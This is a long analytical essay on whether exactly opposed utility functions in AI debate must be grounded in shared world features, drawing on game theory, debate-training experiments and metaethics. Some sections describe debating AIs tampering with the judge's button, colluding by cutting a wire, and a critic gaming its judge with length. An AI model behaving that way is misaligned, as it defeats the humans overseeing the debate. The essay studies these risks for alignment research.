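In the proof above, the agents compared every possible lottery. Players in a game usually can't produce every lottery, because each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each has two moves, so there are four outcomes. If both toss fair coins to choose their moves, each outcome has a probability of 1/4. Unless they coordinate, they can't give a probability of 1/2 to each of two outcomes that differ in both players' moves.

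The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that players with opposed preferences over the outcomes of such a game must still have utilities that can be rescaled to sum to zero. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no proof of this in the literature and supplied two. Both proofs assume only that the players' preferences are opposed over every pair of strategies in which each player randomises independently.

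One of the proofs works by contradiction. One table lists the row player's gains and another lists the column player's losses, with a cell for each combination of moves. The row player's largest gain must fall in the same cell as the column player's largest loss, or both players would prefer one of those cells to the other. The same is true of the smallest gain and loss. We can therefore rescale both tables to run from 0 to 1, with their 0s in the same cells and their 1s in the same cells.

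If the tables still differ somewhere, there is a cell where the gap between them is largest. As the players gradually shift probability from the moves that lead to a 0 cell to the moves that lead to a 1 cell, the row player's expected gain rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals the row player's gain in the cell with the largest gap. The row player is then indifferent between that cell and the mixture, so the column player must be too, and the mixture must have the same gap as the cell. But the mixture's gap is an average over several cells, including a 1 cell where the gap is zero, so it must be smaller than the largest gap. This is a contradiction, so the tables can't differ.

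Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the result to games with infinitely many moves. They also warn that players who are opposed over the unmixed outcomes of a game need not be opposed once they can randomise. The three outcomes worth (0, 1, 3) to one player and (0, −2, −3) to the other are an example.

These theorems cover only the outcomes included in the game. If the only possible results of the debate are that A wins or B wins, the register utilities are exactly opposed. Now suppose each AI can also tamper, which works only if both do it. If they both argue, each expects 0, and if they both tamper, each gets 1. The players are no longer opposed, although nothing about their registers or rewards has changed. To show that they are opposed in every possible world, we would have to include every possible world in the game.

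### How opposed agents can still cooperate

Even agents with exactly opposite utilities can both favor the same plan if their beliefs differ. Suppose that under some plan, A's utility is +1 if event E happens and −1 if it doesn't, and B's utility is the reverse. A thinks E has a probability of 0.9, and B thinks it has a probability of 0.1. Each then has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so both prefer the plan to an alternative worth 0 to each, although one of them is certain to lose.

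In the debate, A and B might disagree about the value of some physical constant. They could then agree to build a machine that measures the constant and presses the button of whichever agent is right. Each would expect to win, and the judge would not affect the outcome.

The disagreement can be much smaller than this. If A gives E a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.55, A expects 0.2 and B expects −0.1. Both would still agree if the alternative were worth 0.15 to A and −0.15 to B.

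Aumann's agreement theorem limits this kind of cooperation. Two perfectly rational agents who start with the same prior probabilities can't knowingly disagree about how likely an event is. If B sees that A is keen to bet on E, B should treat that as evidence about E. But the theorem doesn't apply to agents with limited reasoning or different priors. Someone could also keep the agents apart, so that neither learned what the other believed, and feed them misleading evidence.

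Agents trained by reward may also fail to be opposed because they have learned to want different things. During training, a judge who names A the winner puts a finger on A's button, the button moves down and current flows through a wire. These events always occur together, so the rewards can't determine which of them an AI learns to care about. A might learn to want a finger on the button, while B learns to want no current in the wire:

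| World | A, wants a finger on the button | B, wants no current in the wire | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge presses the button | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Judge doesn't press it | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wire cut, finger forced onto the button | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The AIs are opposed in every situation that came up in training. Later, they can cut the wire and push the button against the judge's finger.

Using two copies of the same AI avoids most of these problems. Copies begin with the same beliefs and will have learned to care about the same thing, so if one wants a finger on the button, the other wants no finger there, and cutting the wire helps neither. It doesn't much matter here whether they care about the finger or the current, as long as it is the same for both. The copies could still diverge during a debate, although it isn't obvious how.

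But copying does not help with a utility function that refers to the agent itself. If an AI wants a high number in its own register, its copy, running the same program, wants a high number in a different register, so both would gain by overwriting the registers. Designers would have to make sure both copies cared about the same register, or about the verdict.

If the designers succeed in making the two AIs exactly opposed, each AI has a reason to stop the other from tampering. If A used its circuits to transmit a radio signal that interfered with the button, B could try to jam the signal. But this only works if B can counter what A does, and manipulating a judge may be easier than protecting one. Tampering is also a problem outside debates, since a single AI that gets its reward from a button could force someone's finger onto it. The designers therefore need a way to prevent tampering that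 doesn't rely on the opponent.

One proposal makes two AIs exactly opposed by putting their rewards completely out of their reach. Both run on indestructible computers of unlimited power, and each is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A single reward signal enters from the world and splits, so that one AI gets r and the other gets −r. The split happens behind a Cartesian boundary, a perfect barrier between an agent's workings and the rest of the world, so neither AI can change its own reward.

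The usual objection is that this assumes away the main difficulty, which is that real machines are part of the world and their measuring devices can fail. An engineer who wants a machine to maximise the amount of blue in a room has to stop it from holding a blue card in front of its camera, and the boundary doesn't help with that. The AIs behind the boundary have opposite preferences about the signal that reaches them. If that signal is supposed to report the winner of a debate, one of them can still gain by corrupting it before it arrives, and the other will try to prevent this. So the proposal shows that two agents can be exactly opposed in principle, but not that they can be exactly opposed about who wins the debate.

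### Training with opposed rewards

Researchers have recently trained language models on opposed rewards, sometimes using a single model for both sides, much like the proposal to use copies. In the experiments below, the models could only write text or choose moves in a game, so the results are evidence about whether opposed rewards produce opposed behaviour in ordinary play, but not about what the models would do if they could change their rewards directly.

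In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple version of poker and a negotiation game. The prompt specified which side the model was playing, and one side's reward was always the negative of the other's. The model became a better player, and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

This depended on treating the two sides separately. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win by that player is less impressive. Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the reward for each side in each game, and trained the model on how far each result differed from that average. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

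*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that opposed rewards can cancel out completely in a common training method, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. Suppose the trainer scores every answer once from each side and puts all the scores in the same group. An answer that gets r from one side gets −r from the other, so the group's average is exactly zero. The training then pushes the model equally towards and away from each answer, so it learns nothing about how to play. This doesn't happen if the trainer uses a separate copy of the model for each side. A shared model can also learn opposed behaviour, but only if its training distinguishes between the sides.

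In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested something closer to the debate with the button. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times on whether it was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

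In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer ones. The critic was opposing the solver, but this did not help the judge find the truth. Kenton and colleagues then limited criticisms to 150 words, and the judge remained reliable for much longer than when it saw only the solutions. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

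The word limit also made the rewards slightly less opposed. A critic who exceeded it lost some reward that the solver did not gain, so the critic could do better by keeping to the limit even when this made no difference to the solver. The designers accepted slightly less opposition to get a more useful contest.

In another experiment, opposed incentives produced little change in behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one small language model, the prover, to break a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, to judge how likely each smaller claim was to be true. The prover was supposed to learn to find claims the estimator misjudged, but it behaved much as it had before training, and its rewards were mostly negative or close to zero. The estimator did not steadily improve either, and in a sample debate its estimates stayed near 50%.

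Guan and Hou argue that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that larger models would not necessarily solve the problem. But their models had at most eight billion parameters, their debates were short and the rewards were noisy, so their results are weak evidence about more capable systems. The two agents' incentives also weren't exactly opposed, because the prover earned additional rewards for leading the debate to a correct answer, which the estimator had no incentive to prevent.

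## Whether exact opposition forces a shared quantity

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed testing a method of grounding by checking whether it can ground both U and −U. He also asked the converse question of whether two agents that are exactly opposed in every possible world must be opposed about something in the world.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong thinks the answer is probably yes. His reasoning has five steps:

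1. U and V are exactly opposed, so U(w) = −V(w) for every possible world w.
2. Every action leads to some possible world, so nothing anyone does can break this equality.
3. Therefore, either U and V are opposed on some grounded concept, or both contain exhaustive lists of cases.
4. Neither function is absurdly complicated, meaning more complicated than the universe. This rules out exhaustive lists.
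5. Therefore, U and V are probably grounded.

The concept need not be the one the designers had in mind. They might have intended U to measure human happiness when it measures the current in a wire. V must then measure the absence of current, and the two agents will stay opposed whether someone cuts, replaces or modifies the wire. The debaters who cared about their own reward registers fail at step 1, because overwriting both registers raised the utility of both.

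Armstrong says he can't be fully confident in the conclusion, but he would treat exact opposition as a strong indication that the utilities are grounded. He also limits the argument to functions that depend at least partly on the world, excluding functions of mathematical facts. For example, one agent might want the trillionth digit of π to be high and another might want it to be low. They are exactly opposed, but the digit is the same in every world, so each agent gives all worlds the same utility.

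### What counts as a shared quantity

In one sense the conclusion can't be false, because if V = −U, both agents' utilities depend on U(w). A feature's definition may not mention the utility function, but that requirement is easy to meet. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each world and assigns it a utility of +1 for heads and −1 for tails. We can list the worlds that got heads and define a property as "being on this list". Both agents' utilities depend on that property, and its definition mentions neither utility function. The property also sorts the worlds into just two groups, so we can't exclude it by requiring features to group many worlds together.

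Armstrong's conclusion therefore needs an independent standard for what counts as a feature. One option is to require a short physical description, which would include the current in a wire but exclude the coin-toss property. This requirement needs a length limit. If any description simpler than the universe will do, step 4 already implies that U depends on a feature, whether or not V exists. If the limit is stricter, step 4 isn't enough, because a function could be much simpler than the universe and still take a billion pages to describe.

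Some strange quantities also meet this standard. Imagine a simple computer that simulates the universe by writing 0s and 1s on a tape. The number of 1s to the right of its reading head is easy to describe, but it is hard to see why anyone would care about it. Happiness, by contrast, may have no short physical description.

Another option is to require that a feature can have effects, as an electric current does when it moves a needle. This standard fits Armstrong's exclusion of mathematical facts, since the digits of π can't move anything. But it also excludes the total amount of pain in history. Each pain has effects, but the total isn't complete until history ends, when nothing is left for it to affect. Many people would want a utility function to depend on a total like that.

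A third standard is naturalness, the philosopher David Lewis's term for how far a property marks a real similarity between things. Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, uses it to test whether a property is disjunctive, meaning just a string of alternatives joined by "or". A property is disjunctive to the extent that it is much less natural than the alternatives. Having an electric charge means having a positive or negative one, but being charged is about as natural as either alternative, so it passes as a single property. "Being world 1, world 4 or world 5" in the earlier table does worse, because pain, company and rain each vary across those three worlds.

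Naturalness seems closest to what Armstrong needs, since it concerns whether worlds with the same utility are alike. But we can't tell from exact opposition whether a utility function is natural, because two agents with opposite coin-toss utilities are as exactly opposed as two who disagree about the current in a wire.

### Copies, references and coincidence

Step 3 assumes that a utility function either is grounded in a concept or is an exhaustive list, but it could also be a rule with exceptions. When someone changed the utility of world 6 from −4 to 3, the woman's utilities still followed from her weights in the other seven worlds. An enemy who reverses all her preferences can give world 6 a utility of −3. The two are then exactly opposed there too, although neither can explain the utility they assign it. Her function is only slightly more complicated than before, so step 4 doesn't exclude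 it.

Armstrong's argument also overlooks how the enemy's utilities might have arisen. The enemy may never have thought about pain, company or rain. Someone could have copied the woman's eight numbers and changed the signs. Or his utility function could simply be "minus whatever hers is", in which case he needs no list of his own.

If her utilities change, it matters whether he copied them or defined his own by reference to them. Suppose he copied her original list with the signs reversed, so that world 6 is worth 4 to him. After the change, world 6 is worth 3 to her, and they can both gain by moving there from world 3, which is worth 0 to each. If he had defined his utilities by reference to hers, world 6 would now be worth −3 to him and they would still be opposed.

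Exact opposition is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose two agents each give 20 worlds a utility of +1 or −1, and they disagree about all 20. If they had chosen by independent coin tosses, the probability of this would be 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Even if we had initially thought independent choices were a thousand times more likely than a common origin that guaranteed opposition, the odds would now be about 1,049 to 1 in favour of the common origin.

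But the common origin could be a feature both agents care about, a copied list or a reference, and each of these would make opposition certain. If we thought copying was twice as likely as a shared feature before seeing the opposition, we should still think so after seeing it. Any preference for the shared feature needs another reason, such as the belief that people rarely write long lists.

Copying with a change of sign also requires little extra description. We can turn a program that calculates U into one that calculates −U by adding one instruction to reverse the sign of the output. This instruction is the same length however long the original program is, so negation adds only a constant to the length of the description, and V needs almost no further explanation however complicated U is.

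Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, treats this as a danger. If engineers gave an AI an exact representation of human values, a very similar design would pursue the worst outcome by those values. His example is a cosmic ray that flips the sign of the AI's utility function.

Something like this happened on a small scale when researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty term, and the model kept writing natural language. The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. It learned this from the same ratings with the sign reversed, without a separate account of what bad text was like.

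### Artificial and imaginary quantities

Armstrong has suggested a utility function that would make this kind of error harmless. Let X be some trivial feature that an agent can set to 1 or −1, such as whether a lamp is on or off. Let W measure how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and let

U = XW

If W is the share of people who are free from pain, the extreme cases are:

| World | X | W | Utility to a maximiser of U | Utility to a minimiser of U |
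|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, nobody in pain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lamp off, nobody in pain | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lamp on, everyone in pain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp off, everyone in pain | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents are exactly opposed in every world. Yet either agent, acting alone, will relieve everyone's pain. The maximiser will then leave the lamp on, and the minimiser will turn it off. Someone watching them would probably conclude that both cared about pain and disagreed only about lamps.

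That would be a mistake. If the lamp were stuck on, the minimiser would want everyone to be in pain, because 0 is better for it than −1. If the lamp were stuck off, the maximiser would want the same. The agents are opposed over the product of X and W, an artificial compound designed to protect against a reversed sign. U does depend on features, so Armstrong's conclusion is true here. But the opposition between the agents doesn't reveal that both would produce the same painless world if they were free to set the lamp.

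In a simpler version, Armstrong picks two excellent outcomes and gives one a utility of 1, the other −1 and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which lotteries the agents can bring about, a maximiser produces the first outcome and a minimiser produces the second. Step 4 doesn't rule this function out, because two special cases and a default are not complicated, even though Armstrong stipulated both the 1 and the −1.

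Yudkowsky considers a similar device and rejects it. Engineers could give an AI's utility function an extra term that makes a sheet of paper with a particular code number on it the worst possible event. If the function's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these sheets instead of producing what humans most dread. But an AI that examined its own utility function might realise that nobody would write that number if the function didn't mention it. It would then have a reason to leave the term out of any successor it built. This is an objection to at least some stipulated exceptions, because an agent that can redesign itself may not keep them.

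Two agents can also be opposed about something that doesn't exist. Eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose two AIs are both certain that phlogiston exists, and one tries to maximise it while the other tries to minimise it. If they have the same theories about where it is, each will try to undo the other's work.

Armstrong's argument can accommodate this if phlogiston could have existed. The amount of phlogiston is then a feature that varies between possible worlds and is zero in ours. But suppose phlogiston is impossible, perhaps because no substance could have all the properties the chemists ascribed to it. The amount is then zero in every possible world, so U and −U are both zero everywhere. The maximiser and the minimiser are exactly opposed, yet they have the same utility function. An agent whose only goal is to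 draw as many round squares as possible has that utility function too. A utility function that only assigns numbers to possible worlds therefore can't explain why these three agents behave so differently.

### Whether matching functions have the same content

Can two utility functions that match in every possible world still be about different things? Philosophers have had a similar dispute about ethics since Frank Jackson argued, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), that moral properties are descriptive properties. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* explains the argument using right acts as an example.

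Suppose we wrote a complete description of every possible right act, including how it relates to everything else in its world, and labelled these descriptions D₁, D₂ and so on. Every right act fits one of them, and no other act does, because two acts can't differ in whether they are right unless they differ in some other respect. Philosophers call this principle supervenience. So "is right" and "is D₁ or D₂ or …" apply to exactly the same acts in every possible world. Jackson argues that properties that apply to the same things in every possible world are the same property. If so, rightness is the property of fitting one of those descriptions.

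Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that the supervenience principle Jackson cites is too weak for this argument, and that the stronger principles Jackson would need are more doubtful. That objection doesn't affect utility functions over worlds, because a function assigns each complete world only one number.

Suppose a utility function gives a value of 3 to every world in which it rains for exactly three days. Raining for exactly three days and being on the list of worlds with a utility of 3 coincide in every possible world. If Jackson is right, they are the same property, and "grounded concept" and "exhaustive list" are two ways of describing it. His view wouldn't help us exclude the coin-toss property either, because, as *Naturalism and Normativity* points out, he accepts that moral properties could be descriptive even if the descriptions had no pattern.

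The usual objection to Jackson is that having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties, even though a closed figure with straight sides has one if and only if it has the other. Suppose one agent's utility is the number of closed, straight-sided figures on a page that have three sides, and another's is minus the number that have three angles. The two agents are exactly opposed in every world. But if the objection is right, one cares about sides and the other about angles, and there need not be a single quantity that both care about.

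Jackson thinks there is only one property in cases like this. Discussing equilateral and equiangular triangles in *Why We Need A-Intensions* (2004), he suggests that the two descriptions could differ in meaning but represent the world in the same way, just as polar and Cartesian coordinates can be used to describe the same circle. Jackson and the philosopher Bart Streumer also worry that distinguishing properties that always coincide will leave us with an absurd number of them, because we can invent endless predicates that apply to the same things. But as Suikkanen notes, their opponents need only claim that some of these predicates refer to different properties.

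Elliott Sober tried to show that having three sides and having three angles have different effects. In his example, one machine detects closed figures with straight sides, however many angles they have, and another detects anything with three angles, whether or not it is closed or has straight sides. A triangle sets off both. Sober argues that having three sides sets off the first machine and having three angles sets off the second, so they must be different properties.

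Suikkanen finds this appealing but admits it is controversial. One problem is that each machine responds to something more general than being a triangle. A square would set off the first machine, and an open zigzag with three corners would set off the second. So the machines distinguish between properties, but not clearly between two that always coincide.

Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, offers better examples. Only the number two can have the properties of being the only even prime and being the positive square root of four, but the first concerns its place among the primes and the second its relation to four. Nothing can be a round square or a triangular square, yet it is hard to believe that being one is the same property as being the other. Moberger thinks such examples are more persuasive than asking whether "identical" and "necessarily coextensive" refer to the same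 relation, because nobody could answer that question without already taking a side.

The impossible shapes help with the phlogiston case. An agent that wants round squares will experiment with curves, and one that wants triangular squares will experiment with corners. If we say they have the same goal, we need another explanation for why they act differently. A defender of Jackson could say that they represent the goal differently, or have different false beliefs about how to achieve it, but would then be accepting that we can't predict what an agent will do from just its utilities for possible worlds and the facts about those worlds.

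Suikkanen argues that the dispute depends on what properties are. Some philosophers think that a property is just a function that picks out a set of objects in each possible world. On that view, properties that pick out the same objects in every world are identical by definition. But objects picked at random from every world would share a property too. To avoid this, we have to explain why only some sets count. If we say that the objects in those sets have something in common, we rely on the idea of a shared property, which the theory was supposed to explain.

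Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, points out that Jackson himself thought coextension was a strong but not conclusive reason to identify two properties. Stratton-Lake's more damaging objection is that even if "right" and the long description refer to one property, that doesn't establish what kind of property it is. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by investigating water and finding what all samples had in common, not by noticing that the two terms always apply to the same things. Similarly, we could call rightness descriptive only if we found some descriptive respect in which all right acts were alike.

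The same objection applies to Armstrong's argument. If V = −U, the two agents sort worlds into the same groups and rank the groups in opposite orders. To find out whether a feature explains the groups, we have to check what the worlds in each group have in common. A second agent with the signs reversed doesn't help with that.

### Reversing a function that refers to its owner

So far we have assumed that every utility function has one clear opposite. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, noticed that this is less obvious if the function refers to the agent who has it. Suppose a kind woman wants people with values like hers to thrive and people with different values to suffer. If we reverse her utility function, she should want people with values like hers to suffer, but it is unclear whether "like hers" refers to her old values or her new ones.

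| | Kind people | Cruel people |
|---|---|---|
| What she wanted originally | thrive | suffer |
| Reversed, comparing people with her old self | suffer | thrive |
| Reversed, comparing people with her new self | thrive | suffer |

Her new preferences are the exact opposite of her old ones if we compare people with her old self. But if we compare them with her new self, and assume that reversing her values made her cruel, the two changes cancel out and she wants what she wanted at the start. It isn't clear that we should call her cruel, since she wants kind people to thrive. Her utilities depend on whom she resembles, which in turn depends on her utilities.

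Ngo considered a story in which a god declines to take revenge because he is the reversed version of a god who would have taken it. This seemed sensible to Ngo at first, but he came to suspect it was confused. People may take revenge because they enjoy it or because a reputation for revenge deters attacks. Reversing a god's utility function would affect his enjoyment of revenge, but he would still benefit from deterring attacks.

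One reply to Ngo is that an agent's goals depend only on how similar it perceives other people to be. But we would still have to specify whether it compares them with its old self or its new one. The agent could also satisfy such goals by changing its perceptions.

Jackson's work on language suggests a better approach. If he believes there is a blowfly above his head, he believes that the world contains at least one blowfly and one head. He also believes something about himself, which no set of possible worlds can fully capture. Some philosophers therefore use centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual marked as "me". We can write a utility function over centred worlds as U(w, i), where w is the world and i is the marked individual.

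The exact opposite of U(w, i) is −U(w, i), with the same individual marked in both. But an agent with a reversed function will normally mark itself. If Ann has the original function and Bob has the reversed one, her utility is U(w, Ann) and his is −U(w, Bob), and these don't have to add up to zero. So if an AI cares about its own reward register, a copy with the sign reversed won't be its exact opposite.

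## Feature weights, interactions and exhaustive lists

A grounded utility function and an exhaustive list are two ends of a scale, though Armstrong treats them as distinct alternatives. We can start with a weight for each feature and add interaction terms until we reproduce any given list. A function's place on this scale affects how much an agent has to store to use it and how much anyone can work out about cases they have never considered.

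### From weights to lists

Any utility function that depends on n yes-or-no features is the sum of a constant, a weight for each feature and an interaction term for each combination of two or more features. For pain, company and rain, the general formula is

U = a + b₁p + b₂c + b₃r + d₁pc + d₂pr + d₃cr + e·pcr

To find the eight numbers, we start with the world that has none of the features. Its utility is a. The weight b₁ is the change in utility when we add pain to that world, and b₂ and b₃ are the changes for company and rain. Next we take the utility of the world with pain and company but no rain, and subtract a, b₁ and b₂ to get d₁. We find d₂ and d₃ in the same way. Finally, we get e by subtracting the other seven numbers from the utility of the world with all three features.

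In the list where someone changed world 6 from −4 to 3, the constant is 0 and the weights are −5, 2 and −1. World 5, with pain and company, has a utility of −3, which equals −5 + 2, so d₁ is 0. The interaction terms for the other two pairs are also 0. The interaction term for world 6 is 3 − (−5 + 2 − 1) = 7, as we found before. The method works for any list, because there is always one term for each world.

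The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features:

| Terms included | 3 features | 20 features | 300 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and single weights | 4 | 21 | 301 |
| The same, plus all pairs | 7 | 211 | 45,151 |
| The same, plus all triples | 8 | 1,351 | 4,500,251 |
| All terms (the full list) | 8 | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the full list for 300 features has some 20 billion entries for every atom.

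Terms also differ in how many worlds they affect. With 20 features, the weight on a single feature applies in half of all worlds (524,288), and a term for a pair applies in a quarter of them. A term for all 20 features applies in only one world, so it is a special case in the strictest sense. The term 7pcr was a special case because the woman cared about only three things. If pain, company and rain were three of 20 features she cared about, the same term would apply in 131,072 worlds. We might then read it as an odd but general taste for company when she is in pain and it is raining. To single out one of those worlds, we would have to multiply in the other 17 features.

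It is fairer to count an exception as one instruction, which specifies a case and gives its utility, than to count interaction terms, because a single exception can change many terms. Suppose we return to the original weights and raise the utility of world 3, which has none of the features, by 7. The extra term is 7(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − r), and multiplying it out changes all eight numbers in the general formula. With 20 features, one exception of this kind would change all 1,048,576 numbers.

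### When weights are enough

Weights alone give the right utilities only if each feature makes the same difference whatever the other features are. In its section *Factored Utility*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this additive independence and warns that it often fails. A plane ticket and a hotel room for the same day are complements, because neither is much use without the other. Two outings on the same day are usually substitutes, since a tourist who would enjoy either may not have the energy for both. But if the two places are close together but far from the hotel, the outings may be complements, because the journey is worth making only if the tourist visits both.

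We can test for additive independence with two coin tosses. On a dry day, the first toss gives the woman either pain with company or neither, and the second gives her either pain alone or company alone. Both tosses give her a 1/2 chance of pain and a 1/2 chance of company, so if she adds up weights she must be indifferent between them. With her original utilities, both tosses are worth −1.5. On a wet day with the altered list, the first toss is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the second is worth (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5, so weights alone can't represent her preferences.

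Schwarz's textbook, in the chapter *Separability*, discusses related conditions on rankings of sure outcomes. Preferences are weakly separable if an agent's ranking of two options that differ in one attribute doesn't depend on the attributes they share. For example, someone may always prefer the cheaper of two flats of the same size and location. Preferences are strongly separable if this also holds for options that differ in several attributes. Suppose that at £500 a month someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40, but at £400 a month prefers the beach flat. These preferences could be weakly separable, but they aren't strongly separable, because the rent affects how size trades off against location.

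The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that we can reproduce an agent's ranking by adding up a number for each attribute if and only if her preferences are strongly separable. The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, that at least three attributes matter to her, and that the attributes can vary in small steps, as rent can. With yes-or-no features, strong separability is still necessary but not always sufficient.

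Weights that reproduce a person's ranking of outcomes may still misrepresent their preferences between lotteries. The person who cared about pain and admiration had utilities of 5 for admiration without pain, 1 for both, 0 for neither and −5 for pain alone. Weights of 3 for admiration and −2 for pain preserve this order, giving 3, 1, 0 and −2. But this person prefers a coin toss between both and neither, with an expected utility of 0.5, to one between admiration without pain and pain alone, with an expected utility of 0. Under the weights, both tosses come to 0.5.

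Separability fails in many cases where nobody would suspect an arbitrary exception. *Separability* gives the example of someone who wants four friends to be equally happy. She prefers happiness levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether she wants the fourth friend at 2 or at 8 depends on the other three. One response is that we have left out something she cares about. If we count equality as a feature worth 10 and add it to the sum of the happiness levels, the first comparison becomes 18 against 14 and the second 42 against 26.

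The chapter suggests that we could treat separability as a guide to an agent's basic desires. If her preferences are not separable over some set of attributes, those attributes do not capture everything she basically wants. This works well for equality, but just as well for world 6. We can add the feature "pain, company and rain all at once", give it a weight of 7, and her utilities are a simple sum again. We can always make a utility function additive by adding features, so we can't use additivity to determine whether there is a reason behind an exception.

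We also can't always find a feature's weight by considering the feature on its own. In a different chapter, *Separability*, Weirich (2015) imagines a diner who prefers less pepper when tasting it by itself, but prefers two dashes to one on either a carrot salad or a beet salad. The diner's preference is the same for both salads but the opposite of the preference for pepper alone. Weirich therefore defines separability as agreement between the ranking of the parts and the ranking of the wholes, rather than requiring only that the ranking of the parts stay the same in every whole.

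### Dietrich and List's theorem

Additivity is a strong requirement, and an agent's preferences can depend on features without meeting it. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give conditions for this weaker kind of dependence. Their agent considers different properties at different times, and has a separate ranking of the alternatives for each set of properties that might motivate her. The theorem uses two axioms, the first of which we have already met:

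- If two alternatives have exactly the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them.
- If she begins to consider further properties, and neither of two alternatives has any of them, her preference between those two stays the same.

Under a mild assumption about which sets of properties can motivate an agent, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if they come from a single "weighing relation", a fixed ranking of sets of properties. To compare two alternatives, she checks which one's set of motivating properties ranks higher.

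Suppose the woman considers only pain and company. By the first axiom, she is indifferent between worlds 5 and 6, which differ only in rain. When she starts to consider rain as well, she may come to prefer one of them. But the second axiom requires her to rank the four dry worlds as before, because none of them has the new property.

In *Preference based on reasons*, Osherson and Weinstein (2011) describe the axioms as remarkably weak and note that the analysis rests on sets of reasons, not individual ones. The weighing relation can rank these sets in any order, so individual reasons need not have weights, although the word "weighing" could suggest that they do. For example, the altered list puts "pain, company and rain" at the top and "pain and company" below "neither". If she stopped considering rain, world 6 would fall to the level of world 5, and both axioms would still hold.

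So the theorem gives a precise sense in which preferences depend on features, but it doesn't exclude special cases. With three properties, the weighing relation is itself an ordered list of eight sets, and the theorem doesn't limit how a set's rank relates to the ranks of its members.

### What a limited set of features cannot express

The fewer terms we allow, the fewer preferences we can represent. A function with 20 weights and a constant can't represent complements, and even a function with every possible interaction term can't distinguish between worlds that share all 20 features.

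The same loss occurs when we divide a history into moments and add up a value for each. In reinforcement learning, engineers use rewards to train a machine. They often use a Markov reward, which depends only on the machine's current situation and action, and train the machine to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less.

*Separability* gives an example of a preference that doesn't fit this pattern. Some people like a glass of wine now and then but don't want one every day. Suppose someone wants wine on exactly one of the next two evenings, and doesn't mind which. Let wine and no wine be worth a and b on the first evening, and c and d on the second, after any discount for the delay. She likes both of these plans:

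- wine, then none: a + d
- none, then wine: b + c

and dislikes both of these:

- wine on both evenings: a + c
- none on either evening: b + d

The first two totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two, so the two plans she likes cannot both be worth more than both of the plans she dislikes. No choice of the four numbers can represent this simple and reasonable preference.

We can solve this by adding a feature to the description of the second evening that records whether she had wine on the first. We can then assign a reward of 1 when exactly one evening had wine. But each yes-or-no fact we add doubles the number of possible situations, and if someone cared about the pattern of drinking over a month, the description would need to include many more earlier evenings. In the limit, each situation includes the entire history so far, and a reward function for histories can again be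 an exhaustive list.

### The practical case for and against lists

An exhaustive list is attractive mainly because it can represent any preferences over the cases it covers. Nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter or how they combine. If an agent has an unusual preference about one case, the list can include it even if it doesn't fit the others.

A list also doesn't extend a mistaken rule to new cases. Suppose we watch someone enjoy wine on five widely spaced evenings, conclude that a glass is worth +1, and have a machine plan her year. If it adds up weights, it will schedule 365 glasses. A list of the cases we observed has no entry for daily drinking, so the machine would have to request one. An error in a list entry affects only that case, whereas with 20 binary features, an error in one weight gives the wrong utility in all 524,288 worlds that have the feature.

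The most obvious problem with a full list is storage, which grows steeply with the number of features. At eight bytes per number, a list for 20 features takes about 8 megabytes, which fits on a phone. A list for 50 features takes about 9 million gigabytes, and nobody could store one for 300. Someone also has to supply the numbers. A person who could state one utility per second would need 12 days without sleep to complete the list for 20 features, but only 21 seconds to give a constant and 20 weights.

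*Factored Utility* describes a convenient way to ask for the weights. We set each feature's worst value at 0 and its best at 1, then ask how much utility changes between them while everything else stays the same. We can ask this about each feature without considering the other answers. If features interact, the questions become harder because the same feature may appear in many terms.

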